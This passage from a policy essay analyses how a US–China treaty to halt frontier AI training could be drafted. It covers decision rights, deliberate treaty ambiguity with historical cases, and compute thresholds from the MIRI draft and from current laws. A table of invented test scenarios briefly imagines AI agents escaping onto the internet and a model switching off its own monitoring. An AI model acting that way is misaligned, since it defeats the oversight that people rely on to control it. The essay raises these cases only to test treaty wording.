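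Maggi and Staiger also found that whether a dispute body should fill gaps depends on how accurate its information is. If the information is accurate enough, governments can leave gaps and let the body fill them. If the information is moderately accurate, they should write general terms and let the body interpret them. If it is poor, they should bar the body from filling gaps. The body should never overrule an obligation that the text states clearly, however accurate its information. A body can also be useful without hearing many cases, because governments behave better when they expect a reasonably accurate ruling. If they expect mistakes, they are more tempted to break the rules.

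By this standard, a technical body for AI should have more freedom to settle questions about measurement than questions about danger. Its staff could work out the size of a declared training run quite accurately from the code, the data and the chips, but nobody can predict with confidence what a new model will be able to do.

Climate policy offers the closest parallel to the data-centre example. In *On International Cooperation* (2024), Harstad analyses agreements that limit emissions but leave investment in clean technology to each country, as the Kyoto Protocol did. A country that has already invested can cut emissions cheaply, so in the next round of talks the others can demand that it cut more. In 2008 *The New York Times* reported that leaders seeking concessions said countries like Denmark had a built-in advantage because they already relied more on renewable energy. Governments that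 expect such demands invest less before each round. In Harstad's model, this effect can leave every country worse off under short agreements than under no agreement.

One of Harstad's remedies, which would suit a halt, is to keep strict existing limits in force while governments negotiate new ones. A country that has not prepared will find the limits painful and badly need a new deal, so it will bargain from a weak position. In the data-centre example, the text could prohibit large training runs at any disputed site until the two governments agreed on how to inspect it, so that B would lose from the delay instead of gaining.

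### Agreements without a court

The analogy with firms fails in an important respect, because no court can make the United States or China obey. If the manager of the coal mine disobeys the new owner, the owner can fire her, and a court will uphold the decision. A treaty might give a council the final word on a data centre in either country, but the national government would still control the building. Uzbekistan's right over the American base was effective largely because the base was in Uzbekistan. Governments cannot copy the power plant's solution either, since neither country is going to sell its strategic computing sites to the other.

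Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is constrained too. Some researchers have looked to hardware for that confidence. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, describes proposals in which the parties hold keys to one another's AI infrastructure, so that any of them could stop development by withholding its key. If the locks worked and covered every important chip, a halt would not depend on anyone obeying a ruling. But a government could also withhold its key to gain leverage in an unrelated dispute, such as one about tariffs.

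The original theory also assumes that both sides can see what the contract has left out and will reach an efficient deal once they negotiate. During an AI emergency, one government might know much more than the other about the model that caused the alarm, and there might be no time to negotiate. A halt could therefore lose value both because countries hold back from preparing and because the later talks fail.

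Hart acknowledges that economists still have no workable, generally accepted theory of incomplete contracts. In 1999 Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole showed that fully rational parties could often do without residual rights by writing an elaborate procedure into the contract. One party would report its costs, the other could challenge the report, and heavy fines would discourage false reports and false challenges. Hart knows of no real contract that uses such a procedure, and concludes that the parties to contracts are not fully rational.

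Hart and Moore later suggested that people treat a contract as a standard of fairness. If it gives the other side a choice, and that side chooses whatever suits it best, people feel cheated and perform badly in ways the contract does not forbid. Ernst Fehr, Hart and Christian Zehnder tested this with students. Buyers could offer either a fixed price of about 10 or a range from 10 to 16, from which they would later pick a price. The sellers' cost was usually 10 but occasionally 16, in which case the fixed price made trade impossible. Purely selfish players would have preferred the range, since it always allowed them to trade. But sellers who received a low price from the range often paid a small amount to impose a larger loss on the buyer, and buyers earned more with the fixed price.

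Governments might resent a council's discretionary rulings in the same way and respond by, for example, taking months to issue inspectors' visas. This is a reason to keep discretion narrow, but not a very strong one, because competing for their contracts may have made even a poor fixed price seem fair to the sellers, and the terms of a halt would not be set by a competitive market.

### Who could hold the right in a halt

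If the text doesn't name a decision-maker, each state decides for itself, because international law generally leaves governments free to do what no rule forbids. This is the easiest arrangement to negotiate, but it favours whichever government has less to lose from delay.

A council of the United States and China would include the two most important countries, but it could deadlock whenever they disagreed. Nothing like it exists yet. The AI dialogue the two countries agreed to in September is only meant to "exchange views".

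Majority voting among all the parties would prevent one country from blocking a decision. Smaller states would probably prefer it, for the reasons Spruyt gives. The United States and China would be reluctant to accept a rule that let others outvote them, and nobody could force them to comply if they were outvoted. Requiring the majority to include both of them would give each a veto again.

A technical body could act quickly and would know the most about chips and training. But it could not enforce its decisions, so its authority would last only as long as the major powers tolerated it.

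An earlier version of the MIRI researchers' proposal relied on a highly centralised international authority that would also have carried out verification. In their November 2025 draft, Scher and colleagues instead gave most of the verification to the United States and China, which would use their own inspectors and intelligence agencies. The aim was to give each country the assurance it needs while restricting its autonomy as little as possible. A Coalition Technical Body, overseen by the two countries' Executive Council, would keep the few tasks that have to be done centrally, such as maintaining the limits on AI development. The draft divides the decisions as follows.

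| Decision | Who makes it | If the two countries disagree |
|---|---|---|
| General policy, the budget and the choice of Director-General | Executive Council, by consensus | The Council adopts nothing |
| Routine changes to technical rules | Technical body | Either country can veto the change |
| Urgent changes to the limits | Director-General | The change lapses after 30 days |
| Approval of a supervised training run | American and Chinese inspectors at the site | The run cannot start |

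This division is sensible. The Director-General can respond to an emergency without waiting for the two governments, but needs their agreement to make a lasting change. A supervised training run needs both countries' approval, and either country can stop it. The inspectors could misuse this power to extract concessions, but each country would need the other's approval for its own runs. That restraint would weaken if one country had many more runs awaiting approval than the other.

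The Council's rules also have gaps. Each country can veto the technical body's decisions, and urgent changes last thirty days, but it is unclear whether a veto could end an urgent change sooner. The two countries have to agree on a Director-General, but there is no provision for a vacancy, so either country could leave nobody able to use the emergency power by rejecting every candidate. The Council can admit more members, and countries important to the chip supply might ask for a seat. Each new member would add another veto under the consensus rule.

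A standby agreement could not simply copy this council. If MIRI's Council cannot agree, the ban stays as it is, but a deadlock before a standby agreement is activated would leave companies free to continue training. A standby agreement would therefore need to specify what happens in a deadlock, and votes on activation may need a separate rule.

The right to decide can also pass from one party to another. Steven Kaplan and Per Strömberg, whose work Hart describes, found that investors in start-ups often gain control of the board if the company's earnings or net worth fall below a set level. Founders keep or regain more control as the company does better. Similarly, each state could decide most open questions until activation, and a joint body could decide them afterwards. This would work only if both sides could verify that the condition for the change had been met.

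### What each choice costs

A simple calculation shows how a drafter might choose whether to fix a term, leave it open, or name someone to decide it. The figures are illustrative and the units are arbitrary. A misfit is a term that turns out to be wrong for the situation.

| Choice | Initial cost | Risk | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix the term now | 3 | 30% chance of a misfit costing 40 | 3 + 12 = 15 |
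| Leave it open | 0 | 50% chance of a deadlock costing 60 | 0 + 30 = 30 |
| Name a decision-maker | 5 | 10% chance of the same deadlock | 5 + 6 = 11 |

Naming a decision-maker is the better option here. If the chance of a misfit were only 10 per cent, fixing the term would be better, with an expected loss of 3 + 4 = 7. The two options are equal at 20 per cent.

The result also depends on who the decision-maker is. Naming a council of two hostile governments with a 50 per cent chance of deadlock would give a loss of 5 + 30 = 35, which is worse than leaving the term open. A decision-maker does better than a fixed term, which has a loss of 15, only if the chance of deadlock is below about 17 per cent.

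The calculation leaves out the possibility that the decision-maker chooses badly. A 10 per cent chance of that would add about 4 to the expected loss from naming a decision-maker, making it roughly equal to the expected loss from fixing the term. The calculation also treats a misfit as a moderate loss. For a term that might let a catastrophe happen, even a 1 per cent chance of a loss of 1,000 would add 10 to the expected loss, enough to change the ranking.

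### Four questions for sorting terms

Drafters will not have reliable numbers for most clauses, but they can ask what would make each cost large or small.

1. **Will new evidence change the right answer?** If so, a fixed term is more likely to be a misfit, and the drafter should consider naming a decision-maker. If not, there is little to gain by waiting.
2. **Will delay shift bargaining power?** If one side has to make an irreversible investment first, the parties should settle the other side's duties before it does so, or at least agree on who will decide them.
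3. **Does the term need years of preparation?** If so, the parties should fix it early even at some risk of a misfit, because a council cannot train inspectors or install monitoring equipment overnight.
4. **Can a standing procedure correct an error?** If so, a misfit costs less, and the parties can fix a provisional term now and revise it later. If not, they should choose the term whose failure would do the least harm.

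A single clause can contain several decisions, and the parties may need to settle some early and leave others for later. On access to data centres, for example, they should agree early on the duty to grant access, because inspectors need time to prepare and delay would expose the country that opened its sites first. New evidence will change which chips matter, so the parties could agree on a first list of chips and on a standing body to revise it.

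Leaving a term open with nobody in charge of it makes sense only if nobody gains from delay, the work can wait and a deadlock would do little harm. The format of routine reports probably meets these conditions, but the right to inspect a data centre does not.

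## Using vague wording on purpose

Governments can also use constructive ambiguity, which leaves a question open while appearing to settle it. Suppose a halt agreement requires each country to report a "serious incident". American negotiators might sign believing that the clause covers any loss of control over a model, and Chinese negotiators believing that it covers only attacks on vital systems, while each side knows or suspects that the other reads it differently. The same clause could be unclear for other reasons. If nobody thought about accidents in data centres that a company rents abroad, the agreement has a gap there. If the parties roughly agree on what "serious" means and want to judge each case on its facts, they have written a broad standard, like the duty of "reasonable care" in a contract. If they have named a technical body to decide which incidents count, the term is vague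 only until that body rules.

All these cases differ in what the parties expected when they signed, even though the wording can be almost the same. Parties to a constructive ambiguity never agreed on the rule, whereas parties who share a standard did, though they may later argue about facts.

Governments often word agreements vaguely on purpose. *Agreeing to Disagree* (Byers, 2004) gives the example of the 1979 convention against hostage-taking, which governments negotiated after Israel's raid on Entebbe airport. The convention neither grants nor denies a right to rescue hostages by force on another state's territory. The UN General Assembly went further in 1975, when it adopted two contradictory resolutions on Korea on the same day. One called the armistice agreement indispensable to peace, and the other said that lasting peace was impossible while the armistice stayed as it was.

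Vague wording can secure a signature that clear wording would not. It can also gain time and let each government tell its public that it won. It causes problems later, when somebody has to act on the clause.

### What precision costs

Scott and Triantis (2006), in *Anticipating Litigation in Contract Design*, explain why companies accept vague terms even in important contracts. In a database of almost 25,000 contracts, more than half had terms using the word "reasonable", and about 17 per cent had "best efforts" terms. Scott and Triantis compare a contract for a widget weighing ten pounds with one for a widget of "merchantable" quality. If the parties dispute the weight, the court only has to decide whose evidence to believe, but if they dispute the quality, it must first decide which features matter. Vague wording therefore saves effort in drafting but adds effort in disputes.

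A vague term often costs less than a precise one, because the parties pay for a dispute only if one arises, and they may settle it cheaply. If a precise term costs 10 to negotiate, a vague one costs 2, and a dispute over the vague one would cost 40, the vague term is cheaper on average as long as the chance of a dispute is below 20 per cent. A court also has hindsight, so Scott and Triantis expect precise terms where the right measure is unlikely to change and vague ones where it depends on later events.

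This argument assumes that a court will settle the dispute. Without one, the cost of a dispute includes the effects of whatever the parties do while it lasts. If one of them could finish training a dangerous model in that time, the cost might rise from 40 to 4,000, and the vague term would be cheaper only if the chance of a dispute were below 0.2 per cent.

Precision has other drawbacks. Thomas (2023) warns lawyers in *Decision Tree for Choosing Between Vague and Precise Contract Language* that a precise term may reveal confidential information or help the other side get round the rule. A list of forbidden training methods, for example, would show developers which methods to use instead. Thomas suggests using a vague term, sometimes with precise examples, where a precise term would contain errors or invite evasion.

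### Two Security Council resolutions

After the Six-Day War of 1967, the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 242. The English version called for Israeli forces to withdraw "from territories occupied in the recent conflict". The French version used *des territoires occupés*, "from the occupied territories". Israel could argue that it had to leave only some of the land, and its opponents could argue that it had to leave all of it. According to the French diplomat Guy de Lacharrière, whom Byers quotes, some delegations would accept only the English text and others only the French, so the Council needed the discrepancy to adopt anything.

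Both readings were public from the start, so the dispute didn't need a later event to set it off. Governments still cite the resolution, and Egypt and Israel built on it when they made peace in 1979 and Israel returned all of Sinai. But almost sixty years after the resolution was adopted, the parties still disagree about the West Bank and the Golan Heights. Israel held the land throughout, so the long dispute hurt it less than it hurt its opponents.

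Resolution 1441 on Iraq led to a crisis much sooner. The Council adopted it unanimously on 8 November 2002, after eight weeks of negotiation. It found Iraq in "material breach" of its duty to disarm, offered it a "final opportunity" and warned of "serious consequences". If inspectors reported a failure to comply, the Council would "convene immediately" to "consider the situation". The members left open whether states could then attack Iraq without another vote.

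The British government argued that using force required no further Council decision. The Council had authorised force in 1990 to drive Iraq out of Kuwait, and Britain held that the 1991 ceasefire resolution had only suspended that permission, so a material breach revived it. Britain also argued that in the 2002 resolution the members had agreed only to "consider" the situation, not to decide what to do about it. Opponents replied that the ceasefire had ended the permission for good. They pointed out that the 2002 resolution lacked "all necessary means", the Council's usual phrase for authorising force, and that the American and British representatives had denied that it made force automatic.

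Iraq's declaration of its weapons programmes, due in December, was the first test. Brookings' *U.N.'s Iraq Vote Sets Stage for More Friction* predicted that Washington and London would treat a false declaration as grounds for war and that other Council members would object. On 7 December, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Whether False Statements or Omissions in Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Declaration* (2002) concluded that false statements or omissions would by themselves be a "further material breach". The United States and Britain invaded in March 2003, just over four months after the unanimous vote.

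Byers nevertheless defends intentional ambiguity, calling it "a legal safety valve that helps to buy time". He thinks the members knowingly accepted it in this case. France and Russia had reason to expect an American attack whatever they did, and President Bush had recently claimed a broad right to strike before a threat became imminent. Justifying the war on that ground alone might have permanently weakened the rules on force, and a debatable claim under old resolutions did less damage. In February 2003 the French ambassador reportedly urged Washington to rely on its own reading of the first resolution rather than seek a second.

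This argument defends the ambiguity as a way to protect the law, and the ambiguity may have done that. The Council went on functioning, although its members worded the next resolutions on Iraq much more tightly. But Resolution 1441 only delayed the war. That is discouraging for anyone drafting a halt, because the agreement is meant to stop the training, and preserving a legal framework would be a poor substitute once someone has built the dangerous model.

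### Missile defences and nuclear tests

Lawyers can also find an ambiguity that the negotiators may not have intended. In the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to "develop, test, or deploy" missile defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land. They defined a defensive system as "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, launchers and radars. In a separate statement, they agreed that if systems "based on other physical principles" appeared, limits on them would be "subject to discussion".

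American officials had generally taken the ban on space-based systems to cover new technology such as lasers. In October 1985 the Reagan administration, which was planning a missile shield in space, announced that the ban covered only the technology of 1972. Under this reading, the United States could develop and test newer devices anywhere as long as it did not deploy them.

Moscow rejected this, as did Gerard Smith, who had led the American negotiators in 1972. Senator Sam Nunn studied the secret negotiating record and also concluded that the administration was wrong. Reagan's officials insisted that their reading was correct but kept the programme within the limits of the older one, and Congress refused to pay for tests that went beyond those limits. In 1993 the Clinton administration formally returned to the older reading. The treaty lasted until 2002, when the United States withdrew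 under its exit clause.

The treaty outlived the dispute partly because space weapons were years from being ready and partly because Congress, which controlled the money, opposed the administration's reading. It would be hard to count on a similar check in every country that joined a halt. A government might try to get around the MIRI draft's limits on deep learning in the same way, by deciding that a new training method fell outside them.

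The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion" but deliberately leaves "explosion" undefined. The nuclear powers had at first wanted to allow very small tests, but they disagreed about how small. In 1995 the United States proposed a ban with no permitted yield, and the others later agreed. American officials say the ban rules out any test that produces a self-sustaining chain reaction, however weak. The negotiators left that standard out of the text because any definition might have started an argument about what it still allowed.

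In 2019 the head of the US Defense Intelligence Agency said that Russia was probably not keeping to the zero-yield standard. In February 2026 a senior State Department official, Thomas DiNanno, accused China of carrying out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020. Russia and China denied the accusations, and the treaty organisation's monitoring network detected no event that it could identify as a nuclear test on that date.

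A definition could establish whether a tiny chain reaction counts as an explosion, but not whether one took place in a tunnel in western China. Inspectors might be able to find out, but the treaty provides for inspections only once it is in force, which it isn't yet. The United States and China have never ratified it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The ban has still had some effect, because between 1998 and 2025 North Korea was the only country to announce nuclear test explosions. But suspicion weakens it. In October 2025 President Trump cited other countries' testing when he ordered American tests "on an equal basis".

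### Water in a drought

The water provisions of the 1994 peace treaty between Israel and Jordan contain a harmless ambiguity, a harmful one and a gap. Fischhendler (2008), in *Ambiguity in Transboundary Environmental Dispute Resolution*, found that the negotiators deliberately made several provisions ambiguous. Some let each government present the treaty differently at home, and others let the two countries adjust their water shares in a crisis without renegotiating.

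Jordan wanted Israel to recognise its water rights. Israel feared that this would lead to new claims as Jordan's needs grew, and preferred fixed quantities. Fischhendler, Wolf and Eckstein describe in *The Role of Creative Language in Addressing Political Asymmetries* how the phrase "rightful allocation" ended the deadlock. Jordan got a word that sounded like "rights", and Israel got a list of quantities in an annex. The two governments could agree on how much water Jordan would receive without agreeing on why it was entitled to it.

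Israel and Jordan were less careful about an additional 50 million cubic metres of water a year. Their treaty, reprinted in the National Academy of Sciences' *Water for the Future* (1999), requires them to "cooperate in finding sources" for it and a joint committee to produce a plan within a year, but does not specify who will pay. Talozi, Altz-Stamm and colleagues (2019) explain in *What constitutes an equitable water share* that this omission allowed both countries to ratify the treaty, but then led to a "mini-crisis" over the source and the cost. In May 1997 the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and King Hussein of Jordan worked out a solution. JTA, a Jewish news agency, reported that half the water would come at once and half after three years, once storage facilities were ready.

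The 1994 peace treaty fixed most of the quantities of water that Israel owed Jordan but had no rule for a dry year. In March 1999, with the Yarmouk River at its lowest level since 1908, Israel announced that it would have to send Jordan less. It had already cut supplies to its own farmers by 25 per cent. Jordan rejected the reduction, as Kalman (1999) reported in *Jordan rejects Israeli plan for less water, cites '94 peace treaty*. Extra water was one of the few concrete benefits Jordan had gained from peace. Climate Diplomacy's *Jordan and Israel* puts that year's cut at 60 per cent. The governments settled the dispute in April after about two weeks of meetings, according to JTA (1999). Talozi and colleagues report that the joint committee set temporary terms, but Climate Diplomacy's *Lessons from international water sharing agreements for dealing with climate change* attributes the solution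 to a meeting of the two heads of state.

In a quiet year, the parties would have left it to engineers to clarify a clause like this. But Fischhendler (2008), in *When Ambiguity in Treaty Design Becomes Destructive*, found that when the politics and the water supply are both unstable, the parties see a dispute over the clause as being about much more than water. The harm from ambiguity does not rise steadily, because a disagreement that passes a certain threshold can turn into a conflict very quickly.

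The water agreement has lasted. INSS (2024), an Israeli security institute, calls the supply a "stable anchor" of relations and maintains that Israel has honoured its commitment. However, Talozi and colleagues found in 2019 that Jordan was still receiving only half of the additional 50 million cubic metres. Israel and Jordan had another dispute over water in 2026, but Ynetnews reported that it was about a separate sale agreement.

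Better wording might have prevented the trouble in 1999. According to research described by Climate Diplomacy, countries cooperated more in river basins whose treaties were both specific and flexible. For instance, if a treaty gives each country a percentage of the flow, both know how to share the water in a drought, even if nobody predicted it.

### When ambiguity holds

Vague wording is safest when little depends on its exact meaning, events move slowly, and the parties have a forum for resolving disagreements over it. The five cases met these conditions to very different degrees.

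| Agreement | What was at stake during the dispute | Time available | Who could settle the reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution 242 | Control of land | Decades | Only the parties |
| Resolution 1441 | War | Four months | A divided Council |
| Missile treaty | Tests of weapons that were not ready | Years | Congress, through the budget |
| Test ban | Small gains in weapons knowledge | Years | Nobody with power to inspect |
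| Water agreement | One season's supply | Weeks | A joint committee and two leaders |

The water dispute was serious and moved fast, but the two governments had a committee, leaders who were willing to meet, and a quantity they could divide. For Resolution 1441, there was little time, the stakes were extremely high, and the only forum was split. These disputes probably make ambiguity look more dangerous than it usually is, because they all became well known, while many vague clauses never cause trouble and are never studied.

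A vague clause about which training must stop would do badly on all three counts. A large training run may take about three months, so a six-week dispute could last for half of it. No forum exists yet to settle such disputes. Delay would also favour the side doing the training, because one reading lets training continue during the dispute. Delay favours the party holding the land in Resolution 242 in the same way. A company cannot undo a finished training run, whereas Israel could make up a shortfall of water in a later year.

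International law would not reliably settle a dispute over vague wording. Byers describes an old presumption that treaties limit a state's sovereignty as little as possible. The Vienna Convention does not include it, but the German lawyer Jochen Frowein has argued for using it to interpret Security Council resolutions. In the Iraq case, that approach counted against the use of force. In a dispute over a halt, it would favour the government that wanted to keep training. An opponent could reply that the agreement's purpose was to stop dangerous AI, and Byers notes that the United States tends to give more weight to purpose than most countries do. Both arguments would be reasonable, and without a judge the stronger country would have the advantage.

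If negotiators cannot agree on a clear rule, they can at least agree on what happens while they argue. As with a disputed data centre, the stricter reading could apply until a named body rules. A country might abuse this by disputing every run its rival starts, so the pause would need a time limit, perhaps thirty days, and a penalty for baseless objections.

A halt agreement can still stay vague about reasons, as "rightful allocation" suggests, provided it is clear about conduct. The United States and China do not have to agree on why advanced training is dangerous, whose company was to blame for an alarm or which of them made the larger concession, but they do have to agree on which computers must stop.

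The United States and China have used vague wording on purpose before. In their 1979 communiqué, the United States "acknowledges" the Chinese position that Taiwan is part of China, while the Chinese text uses *chengren*, which can also mean "recognises". The difference has lasted for more than 45 years, partly because neither government has had to act on it. A halt agreement would need similar wording about Taiwan, because many of the most advanced chips are made there.

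### "Super intelligence" as a shared term

In a new example from the September 2026 summit, the White House announced that Trump and Xi had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* attributed this to the White House alone, and the Chinese text kept "AI". According to *Beijing Respects U.S. Move to Rebrand Artificial Intelligence as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026), a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson who was asked about the new term said that China "respects the U.S. formulation", but kept saying "artificial intelligence". China seems to be politely accepting that the United States will use the new term, without promising to use it too.

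Neither government has published a definition of the term or of "incident". Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, instead set a political limit. He wrote that the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", as Stan reported in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026).

So far the vagueness does little harm, because the two governments have only promised to talk. It could matter when someone has to decide whether to use the incident channel. Before the summit, American officials had proposed alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security. If Chinese officials expect to hear about any serious accident, they may mistake American silence for concealment when the Americans thought the accident did not qualify.

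"Super intelligence" would be a dangerous term in a halt agreement, because the White House uses it for all AI and MIRI's draft uses it only for systems far beyond today's. A company that preferred the narrow sense could keep denying that its next model was super intelligence until it had finished building it. Translation would not solve the problem, because the literal Chinese translation, *chaoji zhineng*, is also an established term for AI that far surpasses humans. The governments could keep the term in the agreement's title and in speeches, as long as the duty to stop depended on something inspectors could measure.

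### A check before signing

Negotiators can find out with little effort whether they agree. Each delegation's lawyers and engineers separately write down what a clause would require in three scenarios, and the delegations exchange their answers at the same time. The answers have to describe conduct, such as who must stop what and by when. The invented answers below are for the clause "Each party shall suspend development of superintelligence after a serious incident."

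| Scenario | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| A company is six weeks into a large training run when another company's AI agents escape onto the internet | The run stops within a day | The run continues, because this company did nothing wrong |
| In a laboratory test, a model switches off its own monitoring but does not get out | Training continues, because there was no incident | All large runs stop |
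| After an incident, a company with no large run under way uses existing models to look for better algorithms | The research continues | The research continues |

The first scenario reveals a disagreement about the basic duty, so the parties should rewrite the clause. The second depends on technical judgment, so they could let an expert body decide and apply the stricter reading until it does. In the third the parties agree, but the clause may still be flawed because both may have overlooked a way for dangerous work to continue.

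The scenarios should include some that would hurt each side, because the sides tend to interpret the wording differently in those cases. It also helps to ask every question twice, the second time with the countries' roles reversed. If a delegation's answer depends on whose laboratory had the accident, the delegation is defending an interest, and a clearer definition may not settle the matter.

Some negotiators will not want to know the answers, because exchanging them could wreck a deal that depended on ambiguity. Byers observes that the alternative to an ambiguous text is sometimes no text at all. Written answers might also reveal a government's plans. The delegations could instead give their answers to a neutral party, who would report only where the answers differed. Failing that, a government can do the exercise alone by predicting the other side's answers and deciding whether it could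 accept them.

Where the answers match, the parties should put them in an annex to the agreement. In the missile treaty dispute, American officials and senators argued for years over a secret negotiating record. Under the Vienna Convention, such records generally count only if the treaty's text is unclear or leads to an absurd result. An annex of agreed examples, by contrast, is part of the text. It would also follow Thomas's recommendation to combine a broad term with precise illustrations, so the parties could cover unexpected cases without reopening settled ones.

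## Defining the AI training that must stop

Agreed examples are useful only if the clause they illustrate lets an inspector decide whether a particular training run must stop. The inspector has to decide before the run ends, because a developer can copy and hide a finished model. Drafters can define covered training by the amount of computation, what the model can do in tests, the developer's purpose, or a list of methods or developers.

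| Definition | What inspectors can check before training ends | What ages | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation | The planned size of the run and the running total | The number, as algorithms improve | Small, efficient runs and heavy computing at the time of use |
| Tested capability | Results from saved copies of the unfinished model | The tests, as models outgrow them | Abilities that nobody tested for or that later training adds |
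| Purpose | Plans, code, budgets and what staff tell them | The agreed examples, more than the wording | Dangerous abilities that nobody intended |
| List | Whether the method or developer is on it | The list, as new methods and companies appear | With a list of banned methods or named companies, anything new |

### All four in one draft

The MIRI draft combines all of these. Its central prohibition, on developing superintelligence, is defined by capability. Inspectors cannot safely test whether a system has the power to destroy humanity, so the draft relies on limits they can measure. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit training by what the resulting model could do, but they point out that nobody can confidently predict this in advance, so they limit computation instead.

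Training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would be illegal. Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors, and smaller runs would need no approval. The drafters set the upper limit below the point at which they would expect models trained with 2025 algorithms to be dangerous, to leave some margin for better algorithms. This limit was also slightly below the compute used to train strong models as of August 2025, such as China's DeepSeek-V3, which used 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. The lower limit is about what sixteen H100 chips can do in a week, which is more than a hobbyist could reach by accident.

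Further training of existing models would have a separate limit of 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, and anyone could download the weights of many of them. The coalition could not recall downloaded copies, but it could try to limit how much people improved them.

Supervised runs could use only techniques on a whitelist, which the technical body would maintain. For a halt, a whitelist is safer than a list of banned techniques, which would let developers use a new technique until the body banned it. A whitelist would also delay harmless work, because developers would have to wait for the body to approve each new technique. The technical body could exempt particular activities, such as training for self-driving cars or medicine.

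The draft would restrict research mainly by its purpose, covering work that advances towards superintelligence and work that would undermine verification. Finding a way to train one model across many small, hidden sites would be an example of the second kind. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they see no other way to stop AI from advancing through better algorithms. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, so the ban would apply to a fairly small group.

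### Thresholds already in law

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, set the threshold at 10<sup>26</sup>. A developer that crosses one of these thresholds has duties such as publishing a safety plan and reporting incidents, but it may continue training.

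Lawmakers could therefore set reporting thresholds high. If one is too high, the public learns less about some models, whereas a ban with too high a threshold would let companies legally build the dangerous one. Most treaty proposals use lower thresholds, and Scholefield and colleagues found a range from 10<sup>21</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup>.

California and New York also regulate by the size of the developer, placing their heaviest duties only on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. This spares small firms, but a halt with the same threshold would exempt a new laboratory that had raised billions from investors and had no product to sell yet.

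The American threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations already misses some of the best models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) disclosed on 4 December that Anthropic had used fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train most of the Claude models it released this year, including some that advanced the frontier. Anthropic later clarified that this figure includes the training stages after the main run, according to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong. Vladimir Nesov replied to backslashN that "most" leaves room for the strongest models to have used more. Even so, a ban on training above 10<sup>26</sup> operations would not have covered most of this year's new Claude models.

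The laws also differ in how easily officials can correct the number. The European Commission can change it without new legislation, and can designate a model that falls below it if the model's abilities justify this. In California, officials must review the definition every year from 2027, but they can only recommend that the legislature change it.

### How a number ages

A fixed compute threshold allows more capable models as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite a threefold gain in efficiency each year, but Ho and colleagues estimate about sixfold in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025). If efficiency improves by a factor *g* each year, then after *t* years a training run of size *C* achieves what would take *C* × *g*<sup>*t*</sup> today. To hold capability constant, the parties would have to lower a cap of *C* to *C* / *g*<sup>*t*</sup>. After one year, a cap of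 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would have to fall to about 3.3 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP under the threefold estimate, or about 1.7 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP under the sixfold estimate.

| Years | Today's equivalent of a 10<sup>24</sup> run (threefold) | Cap needed (threefold) | Today's equivalent of a 10<sup>24</sup> run (sixfold) | Cap needed (sixfold) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 2 × 10<sup>23</sup> |
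| 2 | 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 1 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 3 × 10<sup>22</sup> |
| 3 | 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 4 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 5 × 10<sup>21</sup> |

At the sixfold rate, a legal run three years from now would match a run today at twice California's threshold. Preventing this would require lowering the cap to about 5 × 10<sup>21</sup>, half the size at which MIRI's supervision begins. Sixteen H100s, which the draft lets people keep without monitoring, could finish a run of that size in less than four days. Lowering the cap would therefore work for about two and a half years, after which the banned runs would be too small for inspectors to find.

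The MIRI draft restricts research from the start to slow this ageing. A standby agreement would probably leave research legal until activation, so its limit would age throughout the standby period. If governments agreed on a limit of 10<sup>24</sup> in 2027 and activated the halt in 2030, the limit would already be largely obsolete.

Annual averages also hide sudden jumps. By one estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the computation needed about sevenfold. Some evidence suggests that large runs gain more from new algorithms than small ones do. If so, a sixfold average would overstate how fast a 10<sup>24</sup> run improves.

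Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* suggests that a developer can now achieve a great deal with a training run at MIRI's limit. The company's run of about 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP produced a model that predicted unseen data better than four leading models with public weights. Magic estimates that those models used 15 to 127 times as much computation as its method would need to match them. The comparison covers only prediction, before the further training that makes a model useful.

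Progress may also have sped up this year. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after pretraining, the first and main stage of training. OpenAI published this figure for 13 of its models in November. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated for the testing organisation METR that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen about seven times as fast, at a rate of 0.156 a year.

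*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) argues for a less dramatic explanation, in which OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years and then caught up while applying two years of accumulated research. If so, the pace should slow again. Larger runs also reduce loss, so a sevenfold faster fall in loss does not mean that efficiency is improving seven times as fast. But on both explanations, a limit that governments reviewed once a year could have gone badly out of date within a few months.

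### Computation that a simple count misses

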